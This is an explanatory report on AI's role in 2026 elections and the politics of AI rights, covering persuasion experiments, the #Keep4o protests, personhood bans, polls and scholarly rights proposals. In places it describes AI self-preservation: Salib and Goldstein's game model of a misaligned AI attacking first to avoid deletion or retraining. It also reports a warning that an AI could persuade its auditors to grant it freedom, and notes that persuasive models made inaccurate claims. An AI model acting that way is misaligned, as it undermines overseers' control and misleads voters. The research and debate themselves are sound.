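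The best reply to Stanger and Schneier is that they say too little about listeners. If AI output is only a product, a government could restrict a chatbot's criticism of its policies as easily as it regulates a household appliance. The millions of people who now get political information from chatbots would then lose something valuable, even though the chatbot would not. The companies' inconsistency is a good reason to distrust them, but voters should not lose access to information because of arguments the companies made.

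Free speech rights also don't rule out liability. Newspapers have First Amendment rights and still pay damages for libel. Stanger and Schneier themselves mention a young woman whom Massachusetts convicted of manslaughter in 2017 for urging her boyfriend to kill himself. Her words were human speech, but that didn't prevent the conviction. A judge could therefore hold a developer responsible for a chatbot's words without first deciding that they are not speech.

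Their exception for output that a human adopts would also be hard to apply to elections. Paxton's campaign clearly adopted the advertisement about Genesis by paying to broadcast it. Parsi's campaign approved the material its agents used, but nobody approved each message. The rule would exempt most campaign chatbots if approving the material is enough, but a campaign could hardly use them if someone has to approve every message.

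Stanger and Schneier are more convincing about liability and disclosure than about whether AI output is speech. Their first and third proposals would solve most of the problems they describe, and neither requires courts to give the government unlimited power over what chatbots may tell voters.

### Whose leverage the election showed

Leading the Future's leverage could be measured long before the election by the size of its fund, which few industries could match and everyone in Congress knew about. The election weakened the threat of that spending but did not remove it. The network still has just over $20 million, and legislators planning to run in 2028 know that its donors can afford much more. A better test of its leverage will be whether Congress passes the national rulebook it wants.

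Public First also relied on an AI company's money, although some of its supporters presumably share its concern about safety. The two networks wanted different laws and spent much of their money fighting each other, so the AI industry did not act as one political force in 2026.

Opponents of the industry had leverage too, through votes. On the same day as the congressional elections, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. They were worried about jobs and data centres being built near their homes, not about what AI systems deserve. Still, a politician who proposed legal rights for AI systems would have to explain the idea to those voters, and could expect little help from either network.

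No one has identified any leverage that the AI systems themselves held. They wrote advertisements, answered voters and drafted legal documents to serve goals that people had set. Schneier's 2025 essay warned that the most important uses of AI in these elections might not come to light until 2027 or later, so evidence of such leverage could still emerge. But nothing suggests that StarkFreedom's AI defied Day or held money that he could not take back, and he could have replaced it with another model or a few volunteers.

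## Experiments on whether AI can change votes and political behaviour

Javaid (2026) reported in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that by July 2026 campaigns were training bots to text thousands of voters at once in a candidate's voice. Election results can't show how many votes such bots change, because nobody knows how the same people would otherwise have voted. Experiments come closer, because researchers can randomly assign people to different conversations and compare the results. Most of the evidence comes from four sets of experiments in which paid participants typed messages to an AI system that researchers had told to argue for one side.

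| Subject and date | Participants | AI models | Comparison | Effect | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election candidates, December 2025 | 2,306 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland | Several, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek | Views before the chat, and bots for the rival candidate | Up to 3.9 points on a 100-point scale in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third after a month (US) |
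| Policy issues, 2025 | 76,977 in the UK | 19, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 | People who had no persuasive conversation | 9.4 percentage points on average | 36–42% after a month (GPT-4o) |
| Real petitions, April 2026 | 14,779 in the UK | Seven, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | An AI chat on a neutral subject | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more signatures | Participants signed straight after the chat |
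| AI against human experts, June 2026 | 4,055 on UK policies, 2,888 on giving to charity | Six, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Human persuaders, and an AI chat on a neutral subject | About 13 percentage points, 4.6 more than elite debaters | 14% after a median of ten months |

### Candidates in three elections

About two months before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues asked Americans how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that supported one of the two. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). After three rounds of messages, they answered the question again.

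*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, the shift among voters who opposed the bot's candidate was about 10 points.

A person can move several points on this scale without changing their vote. Somebody whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24, for example, probably still votes for Trump. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the social scientist Lisa Argyle says the bots made people feel warmer toward the opposing candidate without changing how they saw their own. The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day, which is closer to measuring votes. In AFP's *Studies* (2025), David Rand, a senior author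 of the study, says about one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles switched. People stated these intentions just after a chat, and Rand warned that they are not the same as votes.

The bots probably had less effect in the United States because most Americans already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced shifts of more than 10 points. If firm opinions do explain the difference, AI could matter more in a local referendum or a primary than in a presidential election.

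### What makes an AI system persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested which features of an AI system make it persuasive. AI models argued with UK adults over 707 political issues. Larger models were more persuasive, but using ten times as much computing power in initial training added only about 1.6 percentage points. Later training could matter more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that are probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.

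The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind the most, and then sent that reply. This raised the effect of an open model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A campaign therefore doesn't need a leading AI company's permission to use a persuasive bot.

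Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain from tailoring or from interaction. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Their result deserves more weight because it comes from a far larger research programme than earlier work on AI persuasion.

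The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But it made the models less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o followed this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system with every feature set for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, about twice the usual share.

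False claims do not seem to make AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rand suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. If false claims don't add to AI's persuasiveness, a ban on false political claims would protect voters from misinformation but leave much of AI's persuasive power intact.

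### Why opinions and actions came apart

A change of opinion matters little to a politician if nobody acts on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore gave participants the chance to sign a real petition for a cause such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to visit a separate website and enter their name and email address. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a neutral subject such as recycling.

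The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment also gave an average of 8p more from their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions the most did not win the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18, too small to distinguish from zero. Supplying facts about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points,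 and letting the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

The likely explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. For example, Anna might rate a petition to protect trees 2 out of 7, and Ben might rate it 6. New facts could move Anna to 4, a large change, but she would still have little wish to sign. Ben already agrees, so his rating stays at 6, but he signs when the bot gives him a reason to act now. Political scientists call the change in Anna persuasion and the change in Ben mobilisation.

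The comparison between supporters and others was exploratory, so it needs repeating. The lack of correlation is also limited evidence. The second experiment tested few strategies, and all of them raised signing by between 16 and 24 points, so a modest correlation would be hard to detect.

If this explanation is right, a campaign might gain more by using AI to get its supporters to vote than by using it to convert opponents. But signing an online petition takes little effort, and participants did it just after the conversation, whereas a voter may have to remember the conversation weeks later and then travel to a polling station.

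### AI against expert persuaders

Campaigns already employ people to persuade voters, so AI's added value depends on how it compares with them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

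The AI models moved opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers, 5.9 more than the canvassers and 4.6 more than the debaters. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI still moved opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

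The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI's replies slower and shorter. It normally answered almost at once with about 294 words. When it had to wait about a minute and a half and write about 55 words, as the debaters did, it was no more persuasive than they were, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from producing more information than a person can type. A human canvasser might do better face to face, where typing speed does not matter.

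AI also raised more in donations than canvassers did. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21p, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by 7p. The canvassers came from a firm that had been raising money for the charity for seven years.

An earlier paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), reports two experiments with more than 10,000 people on subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage. Chatbots were about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate in the first experiment and about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements in the second. Waldron, by contrast, reports that the largest American effect in the Lin study was about four times that of advertisements from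 earlier elections.

The direct comparison with advertisements is fairer because it used the same people and issues. But Chen and colleagues used older models and told them to build rapport as door-to-door canvassers do. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that models given this approach were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade. The newer, fact-heavy bots would probably have done better against the advertisements.

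### From an experiment to an election result

Suppose that in a hypothetical election with 1,000,000 voters, a campaign's bot has a full conversation with 100,000 of them, half of whom already support its candidate. If 4% of the other half switch, roughly the share of Americans who changed their stated vote in the Lin study, the candidate gains 2,000 votes and the opponent loses 2,000. The margin therefore changes by 4,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points.

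The margin changes by 2 × r × s × k, where r is the share of voters reached, s is the share of those voters who switch, and k is the share of switches that last until election day. The results below are for s = 2%.

| Share of voters reached | All switches last | A third last | 14% last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 votes (0.04 points) | 133 (0.01) | 56 (0.01) |
| 10% | 4,000 (0.4) | 1,333 (0.13) | 560 (0.06) |
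| 50% | 20,000 (2.0) | 6,667 (0.67) | 2,800 (0.28) |

The last two columns reflect how much of the effect remained after a month in the American candidate experiment and after a median of ten months in the comparison with human experts, where AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. Both columns depend on the assumption that switched votes fade as fast as changed opinions, which nobody has shown. A campaign could also hold its conversations in the final week or repeat them, though researchers do not yet know whether repetition sustains the effect.

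A change of 1,333 votes would reverse a result as close as New Hampshire's 2016 Senate race, which Kelly Ayotte lost by 1,017 votes. Most Senate races are decided by much larger margins.

Mobilising a supporter who would otherwise stay at home changes the margin by one vote, half as much as persuading someone to switch, which also takes a vote from the other candidate. The campaign would need to mobilise 4,000 supporters to match 2,000 switches.

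If a rival campaign uses an equally persuasive bot that reaches 8% of voters, it wins back 1,600 votes and cuts the first campaign's net gain from 2,000 votes to 400. The margin then changes by 0.08 points. If both bots reach the same number of people, their effects cancel out. Vargiu and Nai point out that real voters hear many competing messages, whereas in each conversation in these experiments the bot argued for one side.

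### Voters who are not paid to listen

Reaching 10% of voters is probably the most optimistic assumption in the example. Participants in the comparison with human experts talked for a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid them. The firm Convos texted more than 1 million voters during a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, but a voter can delete a text without reading it.

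Chen and colleagues tried to include the cost of getting people's attention. They estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those prices, the 2,000 switches in the example would cost $96,000 to $148,000 with a chatbot and $200,000 with traditional methods. Despite the saving, they concluded that traditional methods were still much easier to scale. A campaign can buy an advertising slot that reaches millions of people at once, while a chatbot has to get each voter to reply.

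Some voters may also resent the approach. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and the same number in the UK. Each person read a description of outreach from a campaign they disagreed with. The descriptions varied by who would hold the conversation (a human or a chatbot) and by its aim (to inform or to persuade).

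In both countries, people rated chatbot outreach more than half a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale, and rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower. They also saw the outreach as less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. These negative reactions were often strongest when the chatbot was only meant to inform, which is a problem for civic groups that want to use AI to explain policies.

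However, people were no less willing to take part when the conversation was with an AI. Average willingness was below the middle of the scale in both countries, probably because few people wanted to talk to an opposing campaign at all. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the chatbot, so AI might reach some voters canvassers cannot.

These were reactions to a written description, so real behaviour may differ. But a campaign that counted only replies could miss damage to its reputation. In the invented election, the campaign would lose half its gain if the bot annoyed 1,000 of the candidate's own supporters into switching sides.

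### Persuading people about AI itself

These experiments give little direct evidence about whether AI could win support for AI rights. None of the ten petitions that Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used was about AI rights. The closest, from the campaign group Liberty, opposed facial recognition, which is one use of AI.

There are reasons to expect AI to have a large effect on opinions about AI rights. The subject is new and, as with the Massachusetts ballot measure, many people have no settled view on it. AI's advantage over human persuaders was also greater among participants who knew less about the issue.

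On the other hand, voters might distrust an AI system arguing for its own rights, as they might distrust a company arguing for its own tax cut. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people who saw AI as risky penalised AI outreach more heavily, and those people would presumably be the hardest to win over. Mobilisation would also be difficult if few people already supported the cause. An experiment could test for this distrust by having humans and AI systems make the same case for AI rights and telling participants which they were talking to.

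### Persuading for a client or for itself

In all four sets of experiments, the researchers chose the AI's goal. Lin and colleagues had bots argue for Harris in some conversations and for Trump in others, and the bots persuaded people in both directions. This shows that an AI system can be a capable advocate for whoever gives it instructions, but it isn't evidence that any system has a political aim of its own.

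Developers have influence even when somebody else runs the campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build persuasive AI could decide which positions their models argue for. A company that wanted its systems to remain property could train them not to argue for AI personhood. Campaigners could get around this by using a small open model with extra training for persuasion.

AI can also influence people in ways that nobody intended. In all three countries in the Lin study, bots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every bot to stick to facts. Rand thinks the models were reproducing a pattern in the online text they were trained on. Similarly, a model might make a better case for AI rights than against them because of its training text. That could change public opinion, but it would not count as political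 leverage for the system, because the system would not be using it to get anything.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with its own aims could try to influence the people who audit it. Convincing ten engineers that it was safe to give it more freedom might help it more than changing 2,000 votes. Engineers know more about AI than most voters, but that may not protect them much. AI's lead over human persuaders was still 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

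## People who campaign for and against AI rights

Jimmy Licon, a philosopher at Arizona State University, predicts that many voters will lobby to protect their relationships with AI systems, including romantic and family ones, "whether or not AI has any moral standing". If they do, AI systems could gain rights through their users' political leverage, without having to persuade anyone themselves and without any evidence about their minds.

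### Licon's argument

The prediction relies on public choice theory, which uses economics to explain political behaviour. A small group with a lot at stake often defeats a much larger group whose members each have little to lose, because only the small group finds it worthwhile to organise.

Suppose a law protecting AI companions would be worth $200 to each of a million users and cost 260 million other adults $1 each. In total, the law would cost $260 million and be worth only $200 million. But a user might well spend an afternoon lobbying to gain $200, while hardly anyone would do the same to save $1.

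Licon argues in *The Public Choice Problem of AI Rights* (Mises Wire) that voters have little reason to think carefully about AI minds. One vote almost never decides an election, so voters lose nothing by being wrong, but they may lose friends by disagreeing with their own political side. The evidence about AI consciousness is so unclear that both sides can find plausible arguments for what they already want to believe. Society could then treat a suffering being as property, or spend money and court time on something that feels nothing.

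Licon's argument has a gap, because Licon identifies the people with the most at stake as users in the prediction, but as developers, advocacy groups and professional associations in the essay. Users are scattered and hard to organise, even if each of them cares a lot. The argument also assumes that opponents lose only a little money. But a voter who believes that God gave rights only to humans may care as much as any user, and so may a parent whose child came to harm after talking to a chatbot.

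AI companions are popular. In *People Are ‘Marrying’ Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them*, Parham (2026) reports that users of apps such as Replika can exchange symbolic vows with their chatbots, and describes a California woman who asked a Las Vegas chapel to marry her to her chatbot. Parham also cites a Harvard Business Review analysis of more than 12,600 uses of AI, in which companionship and therapy ranked first.

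But people can use an AI companion without being devoted to it, and regular users have mixed feelings about AI. In a May 2026 poll, 39% of American chatbot users thought they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*).

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The best test of Licon's prediction so far began in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 and cut off most users' access to the old one. The Decoder reports that thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o and that OpenAI brought the model back as an option. OpenAI (2026) later said that some paying users had needed more time to adapt and had preferred GPT-4o.

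The second protest did not stop OpenAI from removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would remove the model on 13 February. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), OpenAI said that only 0.1% of daily users still chose it. razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o* reports that more than 22,000 people signed a petition to keep the model.

The protesters had leverage mainly because they were customers. In August OpenAI risked annoying many subscribers at once, but by January nearly everyone had moved to newer models. PiunikaWeb mentions an October 2025 report in which 47% of paying users said they subscribed mainly for access to GPT-4o. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of 0.1% of users still using GPT-4o, which would be just 2% of subscribers even if only one daily user in twenty paid. Either most of the 47% changed their minds within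 months or the report surveyed an unusual group.

Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 #Keep4o posts. About half of the posts that described the change with words like "forced" or "imposed" contained demands for rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Expressions of grief and attachment appeared in 13% to 17% of posts, however strong the language of coercion. The rights demanded were the users' own, such as choice and fair treatment. According to The Decoder, few posts used the language of coercion, so Lai treats the result as suggestive. It still complicates Licon's argument, because anger at losing a choice seems to have led to more talk of rights than love for the model did.

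The campaign's formal demands were also mostly about access. Jessica R, in *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Users*, wanted a setting that would let subscribers keep using the model indefinitely. In February the #keep4o Community (2026) condemned the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset", though "asset" describes property better than it describes a being with rights. In May the #Keep4o Community (2026) asked OpenAI to restore the model for paying users or sell access to it as an extra.

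Another petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), shows more concern for the model itself. Its signatories praised Anthropic for promising to preserve its models and interview them before retirement. But they also wanted OpenAI to release GPT-4o publicly, which would let anyone copy or alter it, and a being with rights might object to that.

Most of these users therefore wanted a right for themselves, which can conflict with rights for the AI. A companion with rights of its own might be free to end the relationship, and its user would lose it anyway. A law guaranteeing users access would keep the system at work whether or not it had interests of its own. Campaigners for access could end up opposing some rights for AI systems.

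Licon was right that attached users would organise without waiting for proof of moral status. So far they have mostly lobbied a company rather than legislators, but that may be changing. The #Keep4o group has surveyed 645 people for a study to send to state attorneys general, and a post on a Google developers' forum, *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, describes a submission to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance. The post mentions AI welfare alongside users' trust and access.

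### Groups that speak for AI systems

A few organisations want rights for AI systems. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) names the Sentience Institute, the AI Rights Institute and the United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR). This is an opponent's description, since Brakel works for the Future of Life Institute, which opposes AI personhood. Brakel presents UFAIR as the boldest of the three because it compares bans on AI personhood to laws that denied women the vote and wants more for AIs than the narrow status companies have.

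The Sentience Institute argues that recognising sentient beings as legal persons is an important way to respect their interests. Most of the work described in its *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) is research, including surveys of how people think about AI minds. Such research could change opinions over time, but it puts little electoral pressure on legislators.

The most powerful person Brakel mentions is Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026. His idea is closer to Delaware's AIC than to UFAIR's demands, and he acknowledged that letting AI systems exercise independent judgement carries real risks.

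Other critics of the state bans don't ask for AI rights. Writers at AI Frontiers call the bans premature, partly because legal status might one day help hold AI systems accountable. They may be more useful allies than UFAIR, since a legislator can agree with them without telling voters that AI systems have feelings.

### The coalition against AI personhood

The opposition to AI rights is larger and better organised. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, published a declaration of 33 principles for AI, including a ban on AI personhood. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the declaration's supporters ranged from the Congress of Christian Leaders to the American Federation of Teachers, and from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.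 The economist Daron Acemoglu, who helped develop the theory that elites extend the vote to prevent revolution, also signed.

The institute has separately budgeted up to $8 million for an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, which began in five states. The campaign is about AI regulation in general, so only part of that money, if any, goes toward opposing AI personhood.

The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage and family life, also signed the declaration. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) sets out the group's four main objections to AI personhood: it would make it harder to hold AI companies liable for harm, increase those companies' political power, encourage people to replace human relationships with AI ones, and make intelligence the measure of a person's worth.

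Ehrett expects developers to become the representatives of AI systems because the systems depend on their developers' computers. A company could then oppose a regulation by claiming to defend helpless AI persons. Ehrett also thinks the campaign for AI rights would be far better funded than the failed lawsuits on behalf of chimpanzees.

Ehrett's last objection applies only to some kinds of personhood. If an AI system became a person by passing intelligence tests, people with intellectual disabilities might reasonably worry about what that implied. But companies became juristic persons without passing any such test, and nobody thinks less of disabled people as a result.

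Brakel concentrates on control. A fine may not deter an AI system as it deters a person, and nobody knows whether the threat of being switched off would work like the threat of prison. Brakel therefore calls an AI system's legal responsibility a fiction. Companies can't go to prison either, but a fine costs their shareholders money, which gives people a reason to prevent the next offence. If an AI system has no owners, there might be nobody with that reason.

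Mustafa Suleyman, as chief executive of Microsoft AI, gave a similar warning in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. Suleyman saw no evidence that AI systems were conscious but, much like Licon, expected many users to believe they were, strongly enough to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. Suleyman argued that developers should therefore avoid building systems that appear conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has made a related proposal that would also allow systems that clearly deserve moral consideration. Licon doubts that regulators could enforce such a rule against well-organised companies.

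### What companies want

Suleyman's position also suits Microsoft, because a company owes no duties to a tool, though his warning may still be sincere. Developers could gain or lose from AI rights, depending on what kind of status an AI system would get.

| Status of the AI system | What its developer could gain | What its developer could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Freedom to sell, copy, retrain and delete it | Money, if courts hold the developer liable for harm |
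| Juristic person with its own funds | Protection from liability | Any money the system keeps |
| Person with rights based on moral status | Influence as the system's guardian | Freedom to copy, retrain or delete it |

A developer would probably benefit most if its system remained property but was held responsible when something went wrong. Rights based on moral status would be the most expensive for developers, because a company that could not delete old models would have to pay to keep them.

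Companies that make companion apps have a further interest, because a user who believes a companion really misses them is less likely to cancel. An essay on Philosophy News suggests that companies might encourage this belief while avoiding claiming outright that their systems are conscious. The essay describes asking a companion on the Replika app whether it was conscious and getting the reply, "Of course, I am."

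Businesses can protect AI systems without wanting rights for them, as happened in Missouri. In 2026 the state senate passed Joe Nicola's bill to deny AI systems personhood, marriage, property and senior management jobs. The Missouri Chamber of Commerce and Americans for Prosperity, a campaign group founded by the Koch brothers, objected that the bill would stifle innovation and expand government. A House committee then rejected it unanimously. Parham reports no sign that users of AI companions contributed to the defeat.

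Concentrated business interests therefore mattered in Missouri, as Licon's essay would predict, but they were resisting regulation. The same groups might not object to a short ban like Tennessee's, which puts no new duties on companies.

### What the public thinks

*Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* (Martínez and Winter, 2021) surveyed 1,061 US adults about nine groups, including animals, companies and "sentient" AI, defined as AI able to feel pleasure and pain. Newer polls have used different questions. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025) polled people who had used AI for emotional support. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) tested the declaration's wording on likely voters, and The Center Square's *Voters Split on Whether There's Enough AI Regulation, New Poll Finds* covers registered voters.

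| Pollster, date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Martínez and Winter, 2021, 1,061 adults | Which groups include "at least some 'persons'"? | 33% accepted or leaned towards including sentient AI |
| The same survey | Which groups "should have the right to bring a lawsuit" in at least some cases? | 35% accepted or leaned towards including sentient AI |
| Verasight, September 2025, 353 users of AI for emotional support | Which statement about legal rights for very advanced AI is closest to your view? | Limited rights 38%, human-like rights 8%, no rights 34%, not sure 20% |
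| Future of Life Institute, February 2026, 1,004 likely voters | AI systems "must not be granted legal personhood" and should not be designed to deserve it | Agree 70%, disagree 13%, not sure 17% |
| The Center Square, June 2026, 2,585 registered voters | Should AI always be a tool controlled by humans, or should advanced systems eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood? | Tool 77%, eligible 11% |

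The 33% in 2021 and the 11% in 2026 came from different questions, so support did not necessarily fall by that much. Martínez and Winter told people in 2021 to assume that the AI could feel, while the 2026 poll contrasted rights with human control, which most people want. The 2021 figure may also be too low, because Martínez and Winter recruited people through the website Prolific. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found less moral concern for AI among Prolific participants than in a nationally representative sample.

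The Future of Life Institute's question also combines two ideas, so someone who thinks a suffering AI system would deserve rights but that nobody should build one has no good way to answer. The institute wanted a particular result. Still, an independent poll four months later also found strong opposition, so the wording is unlikely to explain all of it.

People who turn to AI for emotional support seem more sympathetic to AI rights. In Verasight's poll, 46% of them chose some kind of rights. But that poll had a small sample and offered "limited rights" as a middle option, which the Center Square poll did not. A fair comparison would require asking users and non-users the same question.

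Martínez and Winter found that liberals were more likely than conservatives to support personhood for sentient AI, although not a right to sue. In 2026, 53% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans thought there was too little regulation of AI (The Center Square, 2026). Liberals may therefore sympathise with an AI system that can suffer and still distrust any company that claims to have built one.

The same poll found that 37% of people aged 18 to 29 wanted more regulation, compared with 55% of those over 65. Younger people may be less worried about AI, but that does not mean they want it to have rights.

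Letting AI systems vote would probably be even less popular, because people who don't want AI to advise them on how to vote are unlikely to want it to vote itself. In April 2026, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that 73% of US adults thought AI tools should not recommend how people vote, and 8% thought they should.

The 2021 survey also shows how little public opinion can matter. On a scale from 0 to 100, people gave companies the lowest score of the nine groups for how much protection they should have (48, slightly below sentient AI at 50), but the highest score for how much they already had (80). An unpopular group can hold many rights if it has other kinds of influence, and AI systems currently have neither popularity nor influence of their own.

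### Which side has more leverage

Opponents of AI personhood are ahead. They have won laws against it in four states, and their allies include churches and trade unions whose members vote. Public opinion also helps them. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported in October that most Americans had a negative view of AI's effect on society.

Even if all 22,000 people who signed the GPT-4o petition were American voters, they would average only 440 per state. That is less than half the margin in New Hampshire's 2016 Senate race, one of the closest in recent years. Many probably wanted access to a product and would not change their vote over AI rights.

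The opponents' lead may be less secure than it looks, because few people seem to feel strongly about personhood. When the Future of Life Institute asked voters to choose between pairs of its 33 principles, the ban on personhood ranked 19th. Voters cared more about protecting children and keeping humans in control. The coalition can get a ban through a legislature when nobody powerful objects, but events in Missouri suggest that it may lose when businesses object.

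Attached users could become more powerful if somebody organised them. A companion company could do this cheaply by sending every user a message saying that a new law threatened their companion, with a link for writing to a legislator. The company might only want to avoid regulation, but its users would supply the intensity that Licon describes. The number of attached users could also grow, since chatbot use is still spreading. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of US adults had used a chatbot in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

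Some opponents also have an intense stake and would fight back just as hard. The declaration's signatories include Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her son's death. Parents like her can effectively answer a company that claims to speak for lonely users.

A split between the political parties could also change the balance. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that people with emotional bonds to AI may come to believe it is conscious while others find the idea absurd. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median forecast was a 37.5% chance that rights for digital minds would become one of the five most contentious issues in US politics. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers spanning almost 59 percentage points.

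If the issue did divide the parties, supporters of AI rights would need only enough votes in close races to make one party want their support, not a national majority. Suffragists sometimes had enough votes to do this. Today a politician who courted supporters of AI rights would gain very few votes and probably lose more among people who dislike AI.

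## Proposals to give AI systems rights or votes

Few voters want AI systems to have rights, but several scholars have proposed giving them some. The proposals differ in scope because the scholars have different reasons. Some want powerful AI systems to have a reason to live peacefully with humans. Others want victims to have someone to sue when software acts alone, and others think that future systems may deserve protection for their own sake.

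Brakel, who opposes these proposals, distinguishes the "thin" personhood that lets a company own property, make contracts and sue from the "thick" personhood of citizens, which includes free speech and the vote. Thin personhood can expand more easily than the terms suggest, since American companies started with it and later gained free speech.

### Rights as a bargain

The most detailed proposal, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), does not depend on whether AI systems can feel anything. It covers systems that are roughly as capable as people, can anticipate what humans will do, and are "misaligned", meaning they pursue goals humans don't want. It leaves out much weaker systems because humans can switch them off, and much stronger ones because they would have no need to bargain.

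Under current law, a misaligned system is its owner's property, and the police and courts would take the owner's side in a conflict. The owner has good reason to delete or retrain the system because it spends expensive computing power on its own goals. The system can foresee this, so it has a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game in which each side either tries to disable the other permanently or leaves it alone.

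| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

The numbers measure how well each side does by its own standards. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. It does better by attacking either way, and so do the humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

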